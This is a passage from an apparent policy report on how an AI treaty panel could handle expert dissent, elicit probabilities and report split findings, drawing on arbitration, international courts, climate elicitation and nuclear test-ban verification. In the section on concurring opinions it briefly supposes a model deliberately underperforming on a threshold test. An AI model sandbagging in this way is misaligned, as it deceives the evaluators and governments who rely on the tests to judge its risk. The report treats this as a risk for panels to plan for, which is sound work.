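If members dissent out of loyalty to their governments, their opinions add little to what those governments would say themselves. The most direct evidence on whether this happens comes from investment arbitration, in which a foreign investor brings a claim against a state. Each side usually appoints one of the three arbitrators, and the third presides.

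For a 2009 article, the arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg surveyed about 150 published decisions. Van den Berg (2015) later wrote that nearly 100 percent of the dissents by party-appointed arbitrators favoured the side that had appointed the dissenter. Brower, in *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*, puts the number of decisions with a dissent at 34. If dissenters were equally likely to favour either side, 34 dissents in a row for the appointing side would happen by chance about once in 17 billion tries.

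Brower replied that parties' close involvement in choosing arbitrators gives the process much of its legitimacy. The same figures also look less damning given that nobody dissented in the other 116 decisions, or 77 percent. In those cases the losing side's appointee joined the decision against that side (assuming each decision had a clear loser), though some of these arbitrators may have disagreed but kept quiet to stay on good terms with their colleagues. A party will also look for an arbitrator whose known views suit its case, and an honest arbitrator with such views will tend to dissent in that party's favour without feeling obliged to.

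Later studies found a weaker or more specific pattern. In *A question of impartiality*, Gáspár-Szilágyi and Létourneau-Tremblay examined 117 dissents by 87 arbitrators. The number of dissents did not correlate significantly with the arbitrators' nationality or gender, or with whether the investor or the state had appointed them, but it did correlate with appointment by the losing side.

Peinhardt and Miller (2026), in *Dissenting for career advancement*, followed 472 arbitrators from 1993 to 2022 and found dissents in 14 percent of cases. An arbitrator's first dissent favoured the investor 70 percent of the time when the investor had appointed the arbitrator, and the state 76 percent of the time when the state had. Peinhardt and Miller thought their results might differ from van den Berg's because of the choice of cases or how they classified the opinions, though elsewhere they write that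 "almost all" the dissents in their data favoured the appointing party.

They also examined the dissenters' careers. After a first dissent, an arbitrator's chance of being appointed by an investor rose by 11 percentage points, and by a state, 28 points. The chance of presiding fell by 17 points. These are correlations, and arbitrators with strong views might have followed the same path without dissenting. But they fit the idea that a dissent shows which side an arbitrator takes and somewhat weakens their reputation for neutrality.

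It is hard to tell from records of real cases whether arbitrators favour the party that appointed them out of loyalty or because they already sympathised with it. Peinhardt and Miller cite a survey experiment by Puig and Strezhnev in which arbitration professionals tended to favour the appointing party whatever their prior beliefs, which suggests that the appointment itself has an effect. They also cite a study by Rao in which arbitrators tended to vote against their earlier reputations, perhaps to seem neutral.

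Evidence on international judges is also mixed. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), by Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo, found that ICJ judges supported their home states about 90 percent of the time. When their home state wasn't involved, they leaned towards states of similar wealth and, less clearly, towards those with a similar political system or culture. A state in an ICJ case may appoint a judge for that case if none of its nationals is on the bench, which encourages voting for the home state.

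Erik Voeten studied dissents at the European Court of Human Rights in *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008) and found no systematic cultural or geopolitical bias. He found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own governments, but judges' views on how far the court should defer to states explained more of the voting. Judges from formerly socialist countries were more likely to rule against their own governments.

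For an AI panel, the lesson is mainly about how members are appointed. If the developer's home state could choose an expert for the case, that expert's dissent would deserve the suspicion that van den Berg expressed. A standing panel, appointed before anyone knows which models it will assess, has less of this problem. But a member who has argued for years that AI risks are overstated may still dissent in a developer's favour, even with no ties to the developer, so readers also need to know members' public positions and financial interests.

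### Names or anonymity

Anonymity protects against retaliation. Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017) that an international court can't maximise independence, accountability and transparency together. They use accountability to mean mainly the power of states to decide whether a judge stays in office, and transparency to mean the public's ability to see how each judge voted. If governments can see how a judge votes and also decide on reappointment, the judge has reason to fear them.

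Each court therefore makes a trade-off between judges' independence, openness about dissent, and governments' power over judges. ICJ judges sign their opinions and can seek re-election, which puts their independence at risk. Judges at the EU's Court of Justice can also be reappointed, but the court publishes no dissents. At the European Court of Human Rights, judges sign their opinions and serve a single nine-year term, so governments have less power over them.

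The WTO's Appellate Body combined anonymous opinions with renewable terms, and its experience shows that anonymity can give members little protection. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, because it objected to reports he had written jointly with colleagues. Anonymous authors may also be easy to identify. Pauwelyn and Pelc, in *WTO Rulings and the Veil of Anonymity*, used text analysis to find the likely author of an Appellate Body dissent. Only three members hear a case, so even a random guess would be right a third of the time. Authors would be harder to identify on an AI panel of 40, but perhaps only two members would know enough virology to write a given objection.

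Anonymity can hide other influences on a report. Pauwelyn and Pelc also argued that in the most complex disputes, the WTO's permanent staff had the most control and the panelists had the least. A panel on AI would also depend heavily on its secretariat. A member's signature at least identifies someone who must defend the reasoning.

Hiding names also makes bias harder to detect. Van den Berg could count partisan dissents because he knew who had written each one and who had appointed its author. Governments could not do the same with anonymous opinions.

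Signed opinions and a single, non-renewable term therefore look like the best default for a treaty panel. Dunoff and Pollack's argument applies less well to scientists than to judges, because most panel members will return to a university, a ministry or a company that can reward or punish them. If a member has good reason to fear retaliation, the panel could withhold their name until after their term. The decision body should not receive the name before then either, because the government most likely to retaliate may well be a member of that body.

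### A model dissent on a threshold finding

Suppose a panel finds that a model has not crossed a threshold for biological weapons. As in the earlier examples, a crossing requires that the model can do a laboratory-planning task and that this would materially help a novice. Two members disagree about the second condition. With invented evidence and numbers, their opinion might read:

> We, [name, nationality] and [name, nationality], dissent from paragraph 14. We accept the test results and agree that the model can almost certainly do the planning task (97%), but we disagree that this would not materially help a novice. In the earlier trials, most novices failed after performing steps in the wrong order, a mistake the model reliably corrects. The majority attributes those failures to poor handling of materials. We put the chance of material help at 75%, and therefore the chance that the model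 has crossed the threshold at 73%. A supervised trial with an 80% chance of detecting such help would raise our estimate of a crossing to about 95% if it found help and lower it to about 38% if it found none. Neither of us has a financial interest in an AI developer.

The dissenters identify the paragraph and the step they reject, as EFSA's rules required, and commit in advance to what they would conclude from new evidence. A reader can check those commitments with Bayes' rule, which gives the two revised figures if the trial wrongly finds help 5 percent of the time when there is none. A dissenter who started at 73 percent and said they would drop below 10 percent after the same trial would be contradicting their own estimates.

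A government deciding whether to pay for the trial should also use the numbers to work out what a result could settle. Suppose the majority put the chance of material help at 10 percent. A positive result would raise its estimate of a crossing to about 62 percent, so both sides would think a crossing more likely than not. A negative result would lower the majority's estimate to about 2 percent, but the dissenters' estimate would still be 38 percent. If the treaty requires action above 10 percent, the two sides would still disagree about whether it requires action. To bring the dissenters below 10 percent, the trial would need a better than 96 percent chance of detecting real help.

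The majority should have to answer the dissent on the same page and at about the same length. In this case it would have to explain why it blames the handling of materials and what it would conclude from a positive trial. A length limit would help too, because few officials will read an opinion as long as some of those attached to ICJ judgments.

### Agreement on the result but not the grounds

A concurring opinion doesn't change the panel's answer, but it can show how long that answer is likely to last. Suppose all nine members of a panel find that a model has not crossed the same threshold. Five think it can't do the planning task, but that a model that could do it would help a novice. The other four think it can do the task, but that this wouldn't help a novice.

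Three months later, somebody builds better scaffolding and the model completes the task easily. The five lose their only reason for voting "not crossed", so the unanimous finding becomes a 5-to-4 finding that the model has crossed the threshold, even though nobody has changed their mind about novices. This would surprise a government that had read only the unanimous result, but one that had also read a concurring opinion from the five would have known to watch for better scaffolding.

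METR's review of Anthropic's February report was in effect a concurrence, because it accepted the low-risk finding but not all the reasoning behind it. The 2010 minority opinion on bisphenol A was also a concurrence on the limit itself, though the member proposed calling the limit temporary. Similarly, an AI panel whose members agree for conflicting reasons could give its finding an expiry date, or have it lapse when a named test result changes.

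Concurring opinions also affect later cases. Developers will study a panel's reasons to learn which tests count. If a finding of "not crossed" rests on a model's failure at one task, other developers may aim for their models to fail it too, and a model could even underperform on it deliberately. A member who accepts the result but considers the task a poor measure should say so in a concurring opinion before the panel assesses the next model.

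## How can experts' probabilities be gathered and reported as a range?

The model dissent gives a 73 percent chance of a crossing. A panel that wants such figures from all its members must decide exactly what to ask, whether members may talk before they answer, and whether and how to combine the answers. Expert elicitation fixes these choices in advance. Nuclear engineers and scientists who study volcanoes or food-borne disease have long used it where data are scarce, and researchers have recently applied it to AI.

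### Asking more than once

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds, usually without meeting. After each round, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons given, without names, and each expert may revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague. Later rounds also clear up disagreements that arose only because someone misread a definition.

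*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks, including AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. The study ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. Experts judged only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. An expert who expected minor harm but feared a disaster could therefore give points to both.

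The IDEA protocol uses two rounds of estimates and lets the experts talk in between. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question alone and gives a first estimate with reasons.
2. Discuss: the group compares the estimates and argues about the differences.
3. Estimate: each expert gives a final estimate, again alone.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the final estimates by a formula.

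The experts don't have to agree at any point. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask each expert for four numbers per question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies within that range. For example, an expert might estimate that a criminal group would succeed at some step of an attack 20 to 60 percent of the time, with a best guess of 35 percent and 80 percent confidence in the range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence.

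The same group tried this out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine took part and estimated how AI would change a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. In a typical question, experts assumed that a given benchmark task was the hardest one a model could solve, then estimated how likely attackers with that model would be to succeed at a particular step. With ten factors in the attack and five levels of ability, a full set came to 50 estimates per expert per round, each with a range and reasons. The organisers skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85 percent of the time without AI, but such a study still takes weeks or months.

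A treaty panel may have only weeks to judge a new model, so this "if the model can do X" form would suit it well. Members could work out in advance what each test result would imply, then look up the answer when the results arrive. But they would have to update the questions often. By July 2026, the best models already scored about 93 percent on one of the two benchmarks from the ransomware study, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) ruled it out as an indicator.

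To avoid confusion like that over Anthropic's staff survey, the panel should publish the estimates from every round. A government can then see which experts changed their estimates after the discussion and ask why.

### Weighting experts by test questions

In the ransomware study, all nine experts' answers counted equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) explains the method.

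The organisers ask each expert seed questions, which are about quantities whose true values the organisers know but the expert does not. For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. These three values divide the scale into four bins. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true values should fall in the four bins 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time.

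The calibration score measures how well the results fit that pattern. With *N* seed questions, *s* the share of true values that landed in a bin and *p* the expected share, the organisers calculate

*T* = 2*N* × the sum over the four bins of *s* ln(*s*/*p*).

The score is the probability, calculated from a chi-squared distribution, that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. An example with ten seed questions shows how steeply the score falls as *T* rises. In this example, the misses are split evenly between too high and too low, and the other answers are split evenly between the two middle bins.

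| True values outside the expert's 90 percent range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so the method also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, and anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets no weight. The organisers choose the cutoff that gives the combined panel the best score when it is scored as a single expert. They then pool the experts' probability distributions by taking a weighted average.

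*Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) describes zero weights as an accepted feature of the method, but they would be awkward under a treaty. If all the members above the cutoff belonged to one camp, the pooled result would not show the panel's disagreement. A state whose national received zero weight would also have an easy reason to reject the finding.

### Do the weights help?

Cooke and Louis Goossens compared ways of combining experts' judgments in 45 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of them, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). But Cooke and Goossens judged the methods using the same formula and seed questions that set Cooke's weights. That favours Cooke's method and gives little evidence of how well it would do on new questions.

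Eggstaff and colleagues dealt with the second problem in 2014 by using some of the seed questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to score the result. Resources, the magazine of the American research institute Resources for the Future, presents such comparisons for 62 studies as evidence that performance weights help. But success was still measured by accuracy combined with informativeness, so this evidence won't convince a critic who objects to that measure.

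Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared ways of combining experts' forecasts into single best estimates, using 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Their baseline was an equal-weight combination of the experts' medians. Pooling the experts' whole distributions and taking the median of the result improved on this baseline by 65 percent with performance weights and by 46 percent with equal weights. About 70 percent of the larger gain therefore came from using whole distributions, which any panel can do without ranking its members.

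In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Bolger and Rowe criticised weighting, arguing that ten seed questions are too few to show whether an expert is well calibrated. No panel could ask its members enough questions to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration between them, which would take 1,546 judgments by Bolger and Rowe's figures, as reported in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020).

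Seed questions also tend to be related. If several of them concern the same indicator in different countries, one unexpected event can make an expert miss them all. The calibration score treats these as separate mistakes. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should wrongly reject 5 percent of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68 percent of them. In three real social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones, though the implications for individual experts depended on how Calleo modelled the relationships.

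*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested panels of language models and found that Cooke's weights helped most when the pool included unreliable models. Simple averages were competitive when all the models were strong. If the same is true of people, a carefully chosen treaty panel would gain little from Cooke's weights. Cooke wrote in *Resources* that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status, so testing would still be a better guide than reputation. A panel could reasonably use equal weights for its main figure and print the Cooke-weighted result beside it, so governments can see whether the choice of weights changes the answer.

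### The ice sheets again

A panel can elicit experts' probabilities without an agreed model, which the IPCC lacked for faster ice flow in 2007. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) asked ice specialists for probability distributions and combined them, weighting each expert by performance.

The experts' pooled 90 percent range for total sea level rise by 2100 under high emissions included rises of more than 2 metres. The highest figure in the IPCC's 2007 table was 59 centimetres. The experts also gave a 5 percent chance that, with 5 degrees of warming, the ice sheets alone would add 7.5 metres or more by 2200. Bamber and his colleagues advised planners to consider scenarios above 2 metres for this century.

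The charts in *Ice sheet contributions to sea level rise in 2100* mark the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles as well as the narrower "likely" range, which addresses a complaint about the IPCC. Willy Aspinall, a co-author, warned in a University of Bristol press release that focusing only on the "likely" range may mislead decision-makers.

Nobody can check the upper figures for decades, and the study's authors were not neutral about the method. They included Cooke and Michael Oppenheimer, who had recommended elicitation to the IPCC in 2007. But the study gave planners an estimate of a danger that the 2007 table had left out. It also showed why experts should say how the parts of a problem are connected, because allowing for processes in the ice sheets to go wrong together raised the estimates by roughly 15 percent.

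An AI panel would face the same difficulty with a threshold that has two conditions. If a member gives each condition a 50 percent chance, the chance of both is 25 percent if they are independent, but could be as high as 50 percent if the same skill decides both. Murray and colleagues handled this by asking how likely each step of an attack was to succeed if the previous step had succeeded.

### Five experts and one number

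Suppose five experts put the probability that a model has crossed a threshold at 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.15 and 0.10. Their mean is 0.56 and their median is 0.80.

A third way to pool them is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability of a crossing divided by the probability of no crossing. The five experts' odds are 9, 5.67, 4, 0.18 and 0.11. Their product is 4, and the fifth root of 4 is 1.32, which corresponds to a probability of 0.57.

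| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five experts above | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Five experts who all say 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| The lowest expert says 0.001 instead of 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| The middle expert says 0.20 instead of 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

No expert in the first row is within 20 percentage points of the mean. The median matches one expert's view, but it reflects only the larger camp and drops from 0.80 to 0.20 when one person changes sides. Extreme answers have a great deal of influence on the geometric mean, which becomes zero if any expert answers exactly zero. There are respectable arguments for each formula, but a government given only the result could not learn from it that the panel is split three to two.

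A range helps only if the reader knows what it measures. Each expert is uncertain, and the experts also disagree with one another. For a yes-or-no question, the variance of a forecast with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.246 for the panel's mean of 0.56. This is the sum of the average of the experts' own variances, 0.119, and the variance between their estimates, 0.127. Disagreement therefore accounts for just over half of the panel's uncertainty. If all five experts had said 0.56, the total variance would still be 0.246, but none of it would come from disagreement.

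A combined range can hide whether experts disagree with each other or are each unsure. Suppose one expert thinks AI has sped up research by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 and another thinks 2.4 to 2.8. Their combined range is 1.2 to 2.8, the same as for two experts who each say 1.2 to 2.8. But in the first pair, neither expert thinks the factor is close to 2. If the threshold is a doubling, one is sure it has not been reached and the other is sure it has.

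Published studies often report another kind of range, which shows how precisely they have estimated the panel's average. Saeri and colleagues report a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years if nobody takes additional precautions, with an interval from 16.9 to 26.4. That interval is not the range of the experts' opinions, which differed sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes were. Such an interval shrinks as a panel grows, even if nobody comes closer to agreement. A hundred experts divided in the same proportions as the five would have an average of 0.56 with a 95 percent interval of about 0.49 to 0.63, and none of their individual estimates would fall inside it.

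Experts don't necessarily widen their ranges when they disagree with the group. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges on the questions where their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. An outlier with a narrow range may be overconfident or may know something the others don't, and a reader needs the expert's reasons to judge which.

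A panel therefore has to print every estimate, the reasons behind it and the question that divides the experts. The invented entry below shows how this might look for the five experts, with a threshold that again requires a laboratory-planning task and material help to a novice.

| Expert | First estimate | Can the model do the task? | If so, would it help a novice? | Final estimate | Main reason |
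|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | Novices mostly fail in planning |
| B | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.85 | Same as A |
| C | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.80 | Same as A, but the trials were small |
| D | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Novices mostly fail in handling materials |
| E | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Same as D |

The split is entirely in the fourth column. The table also shows that the discussion pushed B, C and D further apart, so another meeting would probably not bring agreement, but a study of why novices fail might. The panel can add the mean below the table if it names the formula. If there is room for only one sentence, it should be something like: "Three of five experts put the chance of a crossing at 80 to 90 percent and two at 10 to 15 percent, because they disagree about why novices fail." For a panel of 40, a chart with one dot per member could replace the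 rows, with the reasons grouped by camp.

### One expert can trip a percentile

Pooling matters even more if a pooled number automatically triggers action. Anterola and colleagues wanted common minimum thresholds for the large AI companies, whose own thresholds are hard to compare. They modeled the expected harm from cyberattacks using numbers they had chosen themselves, and said a mature version should use estimates gathered with the IDEA protocol, along with data from real incidents and tests.

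For biological weapons, they declined to set a usable threshold. They divided an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and found that nobody had published a suitable set of expert estimates for each stage. With such estimates, they would have a computer draw many random values and calculate how much a model multiplies an attacker's chance of success. They would count the threshold as crossed if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a limit fixed in advance, such as a doubling, and if the increase came mainly from the stages that now hold attackers back.

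The 90th percentile is above the limit whenever more than a tenth of the draws are. If the computer draws from each expert equally often, as in the ransomware study, each member of a panel of five supplies a fifth of the draws. One expert who is certain that a model more than doubles an attacker's chances is then enough to meet that part of the test. On a panel of 40, it would take five such experts. With Cooke's weights, the same experts might be given zero weight. States may well want a small minority to be able to raise the alarm, but they should decide that openly rather than leave it to whoever writes the software.

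### Simulated experts

Experts who know both AI and a field such as virology are scarce, so researchers have tried to get estimates from language models. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They compared its answers with those of the nine people in the ransomware study, then used the model alone for eight other kinds of attack.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15 percent. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70 percent. These differences multiply when the factors are combined, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more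 than the human experts did. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable model, even though the instructions said that it could do everything the weaker one could.

That model dates from 2025. Much stronger ones are now available, but their answers still cluster. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. An earlier survey had put the same question to 1,321 AI researchers.

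| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Middle 90 percent of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The newer half of the models agreed even more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points compared with 5.5 for the older half. Kauk doesn't treat the answers as independent judgments, because the models have probably learned from similar texts, including published surveys of experts. The models referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or the like in 18 percent of their explanations. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, all 241 models together would provide about as much information as two independent experts.

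People might also cluster on whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is a much less vague question than extinction. Still, a secretariat should not fill empty seats with language models. If five simulated experts joined the five human ones and all gave answers of about 0.56, the standard deviation would fall from 0.36 to 0.25 even though no human had changed their mind. A panel would also have to explain why it had asked one company's model to help judge that company or a competitor. Simulated experts could be more useful before the elicitation, for instance to find ambiguous questions or the factors that most affect the result.

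### No track record

Nobody has a track record of judging capability thresholds correctly, because hardly any crossings have been confirmed in a way all sides accept. Estimates about biological weapons are even harder to check. Anterola and colleagues note that better elicitation can sharpen them, but that they cannot be compared with attacks that have never happened. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than did "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate prediction records.

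A panel could build a record of its members' accuracy by asking them to predict test results before seeing them. Before Anthropic's virology trial, for example, members could have given a range for the average number of critical failures among participants who used Mythos Preview. The average turned out to be 4.3. Testing each new model would supply more seed questions.

But the seed questions would be closely related, since one surprisingly strong model would throw off everyone's predictions at once. By Calleo's calculation, if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent ones. The panel would need questions about different models and fields, collected over several years. Even then, someone who predicts test scores well may be poor at judging what the scores mean in a real laboratory, which is what the five experts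 disagreed about.

### Vague questions and exact numbers

A precise probability is of little use if the question was vague. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about a future with "pragmatic" precautions but deliberately kept the description brief, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. Their scale of harm also classed financial losses of up to 10 billion dollars as severe and losses above 100 billion as catastrophic, with no level for losses in between.

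Company thresholds have the same problem. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Somebody who knew every fact should be able to answer a question without asking what it meant. "Would the model materially help a novice?" fails this test. "In a supervised trial with 100 novices, would at least twice as many finish the task with the model as with the internet alone?" passes it, or nearly so. But this question is narrower than the threshold, so members would have to say how far the trial's result would settle whether the model had passed the threshold.

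Even with a clear question, "0.57" looks more exact than it is. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. For the five experts, changing only the formula moves the result from 0.56 to 0.80, so the second decimal place is meaningless. A panel could round to the nearest 5 percentage points in the middle of the scale and use finer steps near the ends, where the difference between 1 and 5 percent may determine whether a state acts.

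Quantities without an upper limit, such as damage or numbers of attackers, need more care than probabilities. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) found that experts' single-number forecasts vary widely and that some of the errors are enormous. The average of such forecasts may never reach a stable value, however many experts a panel asks. Averages of probabilities don't have this problem, because a probability can't go above 1. When a panel estimates quantities without an upper limit, it should ask for ranges and report medians.

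Expressing probabilities in words instead of numbers hides their imprecision without removing it. Murray and colleagues published figures they considered shaky partly because specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree.

### Members who want a particular result

A panel member who wants a model restricted has a reason to say 0.99 when they believe 0.80. The effect of such exaggeration on the combined estimate depends on the formula. In the five-expert example, if the lowest expert answered 0.001 instead of 0.10, the geometric mean would fall from 0.57 to 0.34, but the mean would fall by only 2 percentage points and the median would not change.

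Scoring members on their accuracy can encourage honesty if the scoring rule is proper, meaning that experts get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Calleo mentions the criticism that the calibration score in Cooke's method is not proper. Members could also exploit performance weights, because they know that the question about the threshold is not a test question. They could answer the seed questions carefully, earn a large weight, and then exaggerate their answer about the threshold.

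Publishing each estimate with its reasons is a better safeguard, because a member who says 0.99 has to defend it. Asking about each condition separately also helps, since an exaggerated answer is harder to keep consistent across several questions. The panel should collect the first estimates before members know how the others lean, and so how far they would need to exaggerate. If the treaty requires a single number, the median is the hardest of the three to move by exaggeration. But once the estimates are known, governments can also use the median to identify exactly which member they would have to win over.

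## What did governments do with earlier split verdicts on weapons?

Three disputes show how the United States handled split expert verdicts on weapons. Experts disagreed about whether Soviet nuclear tests had exceeded a treaty limit, whether a flash over the South Atlantic came from a bomb, and whether Iraq intended to use a shipment of aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. In all three cases the experts reported to a single government, so a treaty's decision body might act differently.

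### Measuring a bomb from thousands of kilometres away

The first dispute is the closest match to a capability threshold, because experts had to compare an uncertain measurement with a fixed limit. In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Washington did not choose the limit for scientific reasons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Both countries said they observed the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990.

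American analysts estimated the yields of Soviet tests from seismic waves. They measured the P wave, which travels through the Earth much as sound travels through air and arrives first. If *A* is its largest swing and *T* is the length of one cycle, the magnitude is

*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *C*,

where *C* corrects for distance. They averaged the magnitudes from many stations and then found the yield *Y* from

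*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y* + bias correction.

The constants *a* and *b* came from explosions of known yield, mainly American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The bias correction was needed because the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of P waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is cold and transmits them well, so a bomb of the same size looks bigger there. American analysts had known about this problem since the 1960s. When they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965, they got 300 kilotons.

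The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on science, put the difference between the Nevada and Soviet sites at about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). If the true difference is 0.35 and a tenfold increase in yield adds 0.8 to the magnitude, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would look like one of about 410 kilotons without any correction, and about 250 kilotons with half the correction. (The 0.8 is only illustrative, because the official value of this slope, *b*, was secret.)

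In 1977 the scientific review panel of the Air Force, which ran the seismic network, agreed unanimously that the yield estimates needed a correction. But van der Vink and Paine report that it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. The US government at first used roughly that smaller correction. The panel had reason to be careful, since a missed violation might have mattered more than a false alarm. But this built a policy choice into a scientific estimate, and officials who later read "above 150 kilotons" could easily take it for a best estimate. A treaty panel that wants a safety margin should report its best estimate first and the margin separately.

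### What "likely violation" meant

The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. In January 1984, Reagan sent Congress a message with a fact sheet on what he described as an expanding pattern of Soviet violations or possible violations (Reagan, 1984). An interagency committee prepared later reports in classified and unclassified versions, according to Carlucci, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. The unclassified report of March 1987 still called Soviet activities "for a number of tests" a "likely violation" of the treaty.

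That finding gave no probability and did not identify the tests. The administration also used "likely" inconsistently. When members of Congress asked the head of the arms control agency in 1988 to explain the word, he said that the government wanted to be able to verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union was complying but could not, and "that is why we say that it is likely" that the Soviets were violating the treaty. He treated a failure to rule out a violation as evidence that one had probably occurred. A government could reasonably demand proof of compliance before ratifying a treaty, but it should not call the lack of proof a likely violation.

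Defense Department witnesses made a related mistake. The seismic method was usually described as accurate to within "a factor of two", meaning that 95 percent of the estimates for a 150-kiloton bomb would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" be as large as 300. OTA pointed out that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. The chance that two such tests would both measure that low was about one in 1,600.

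OTA instead described a yield as a probability distribution around a central estimate. The logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve, so the distribution of yields has a longer tail above the centre. One can use this distribution to calculate the chance that a test exceeded the limit, if the bias correction is right and nothing else is known about the test.

| Central estimate | Chance above 150 kt, factor of 2 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.3 |
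|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kt | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 160 kt | 57% | 62% | 69% |
| 180 kt | 70% | 81% | 91% |
| 200 kt | 79% | 92% | 98% |

A government can therefore conclude very little from an estimate just over the limit. OTA compared such an estimate to a police radar reading of 58.7 miles an hour where the limit is 55. Officers would normally ignore that reading but write a ticket above 65. By the same standard, a government would need an estimate of about 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation had likely occurred. To allow for error, the two governments had also agreed to consult each other about one or two slight, unintended breaches a year rather than count them as violations.

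A high estimate is weaker evidence of a violation when there have been many tests. If a country explodes 20 bombs at exactly the 150-kiloton limit and the method has a factor-of-two uncertainty, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will be estimated at 225 kilotons or more. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the limit, depending on the method. When OTA's experts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it. An AI panel that tests dozens of models against the same threshold will also wrongly find that some exceed it, so it should report how many models it has tested.

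### Who disagreed about the Soviet tests

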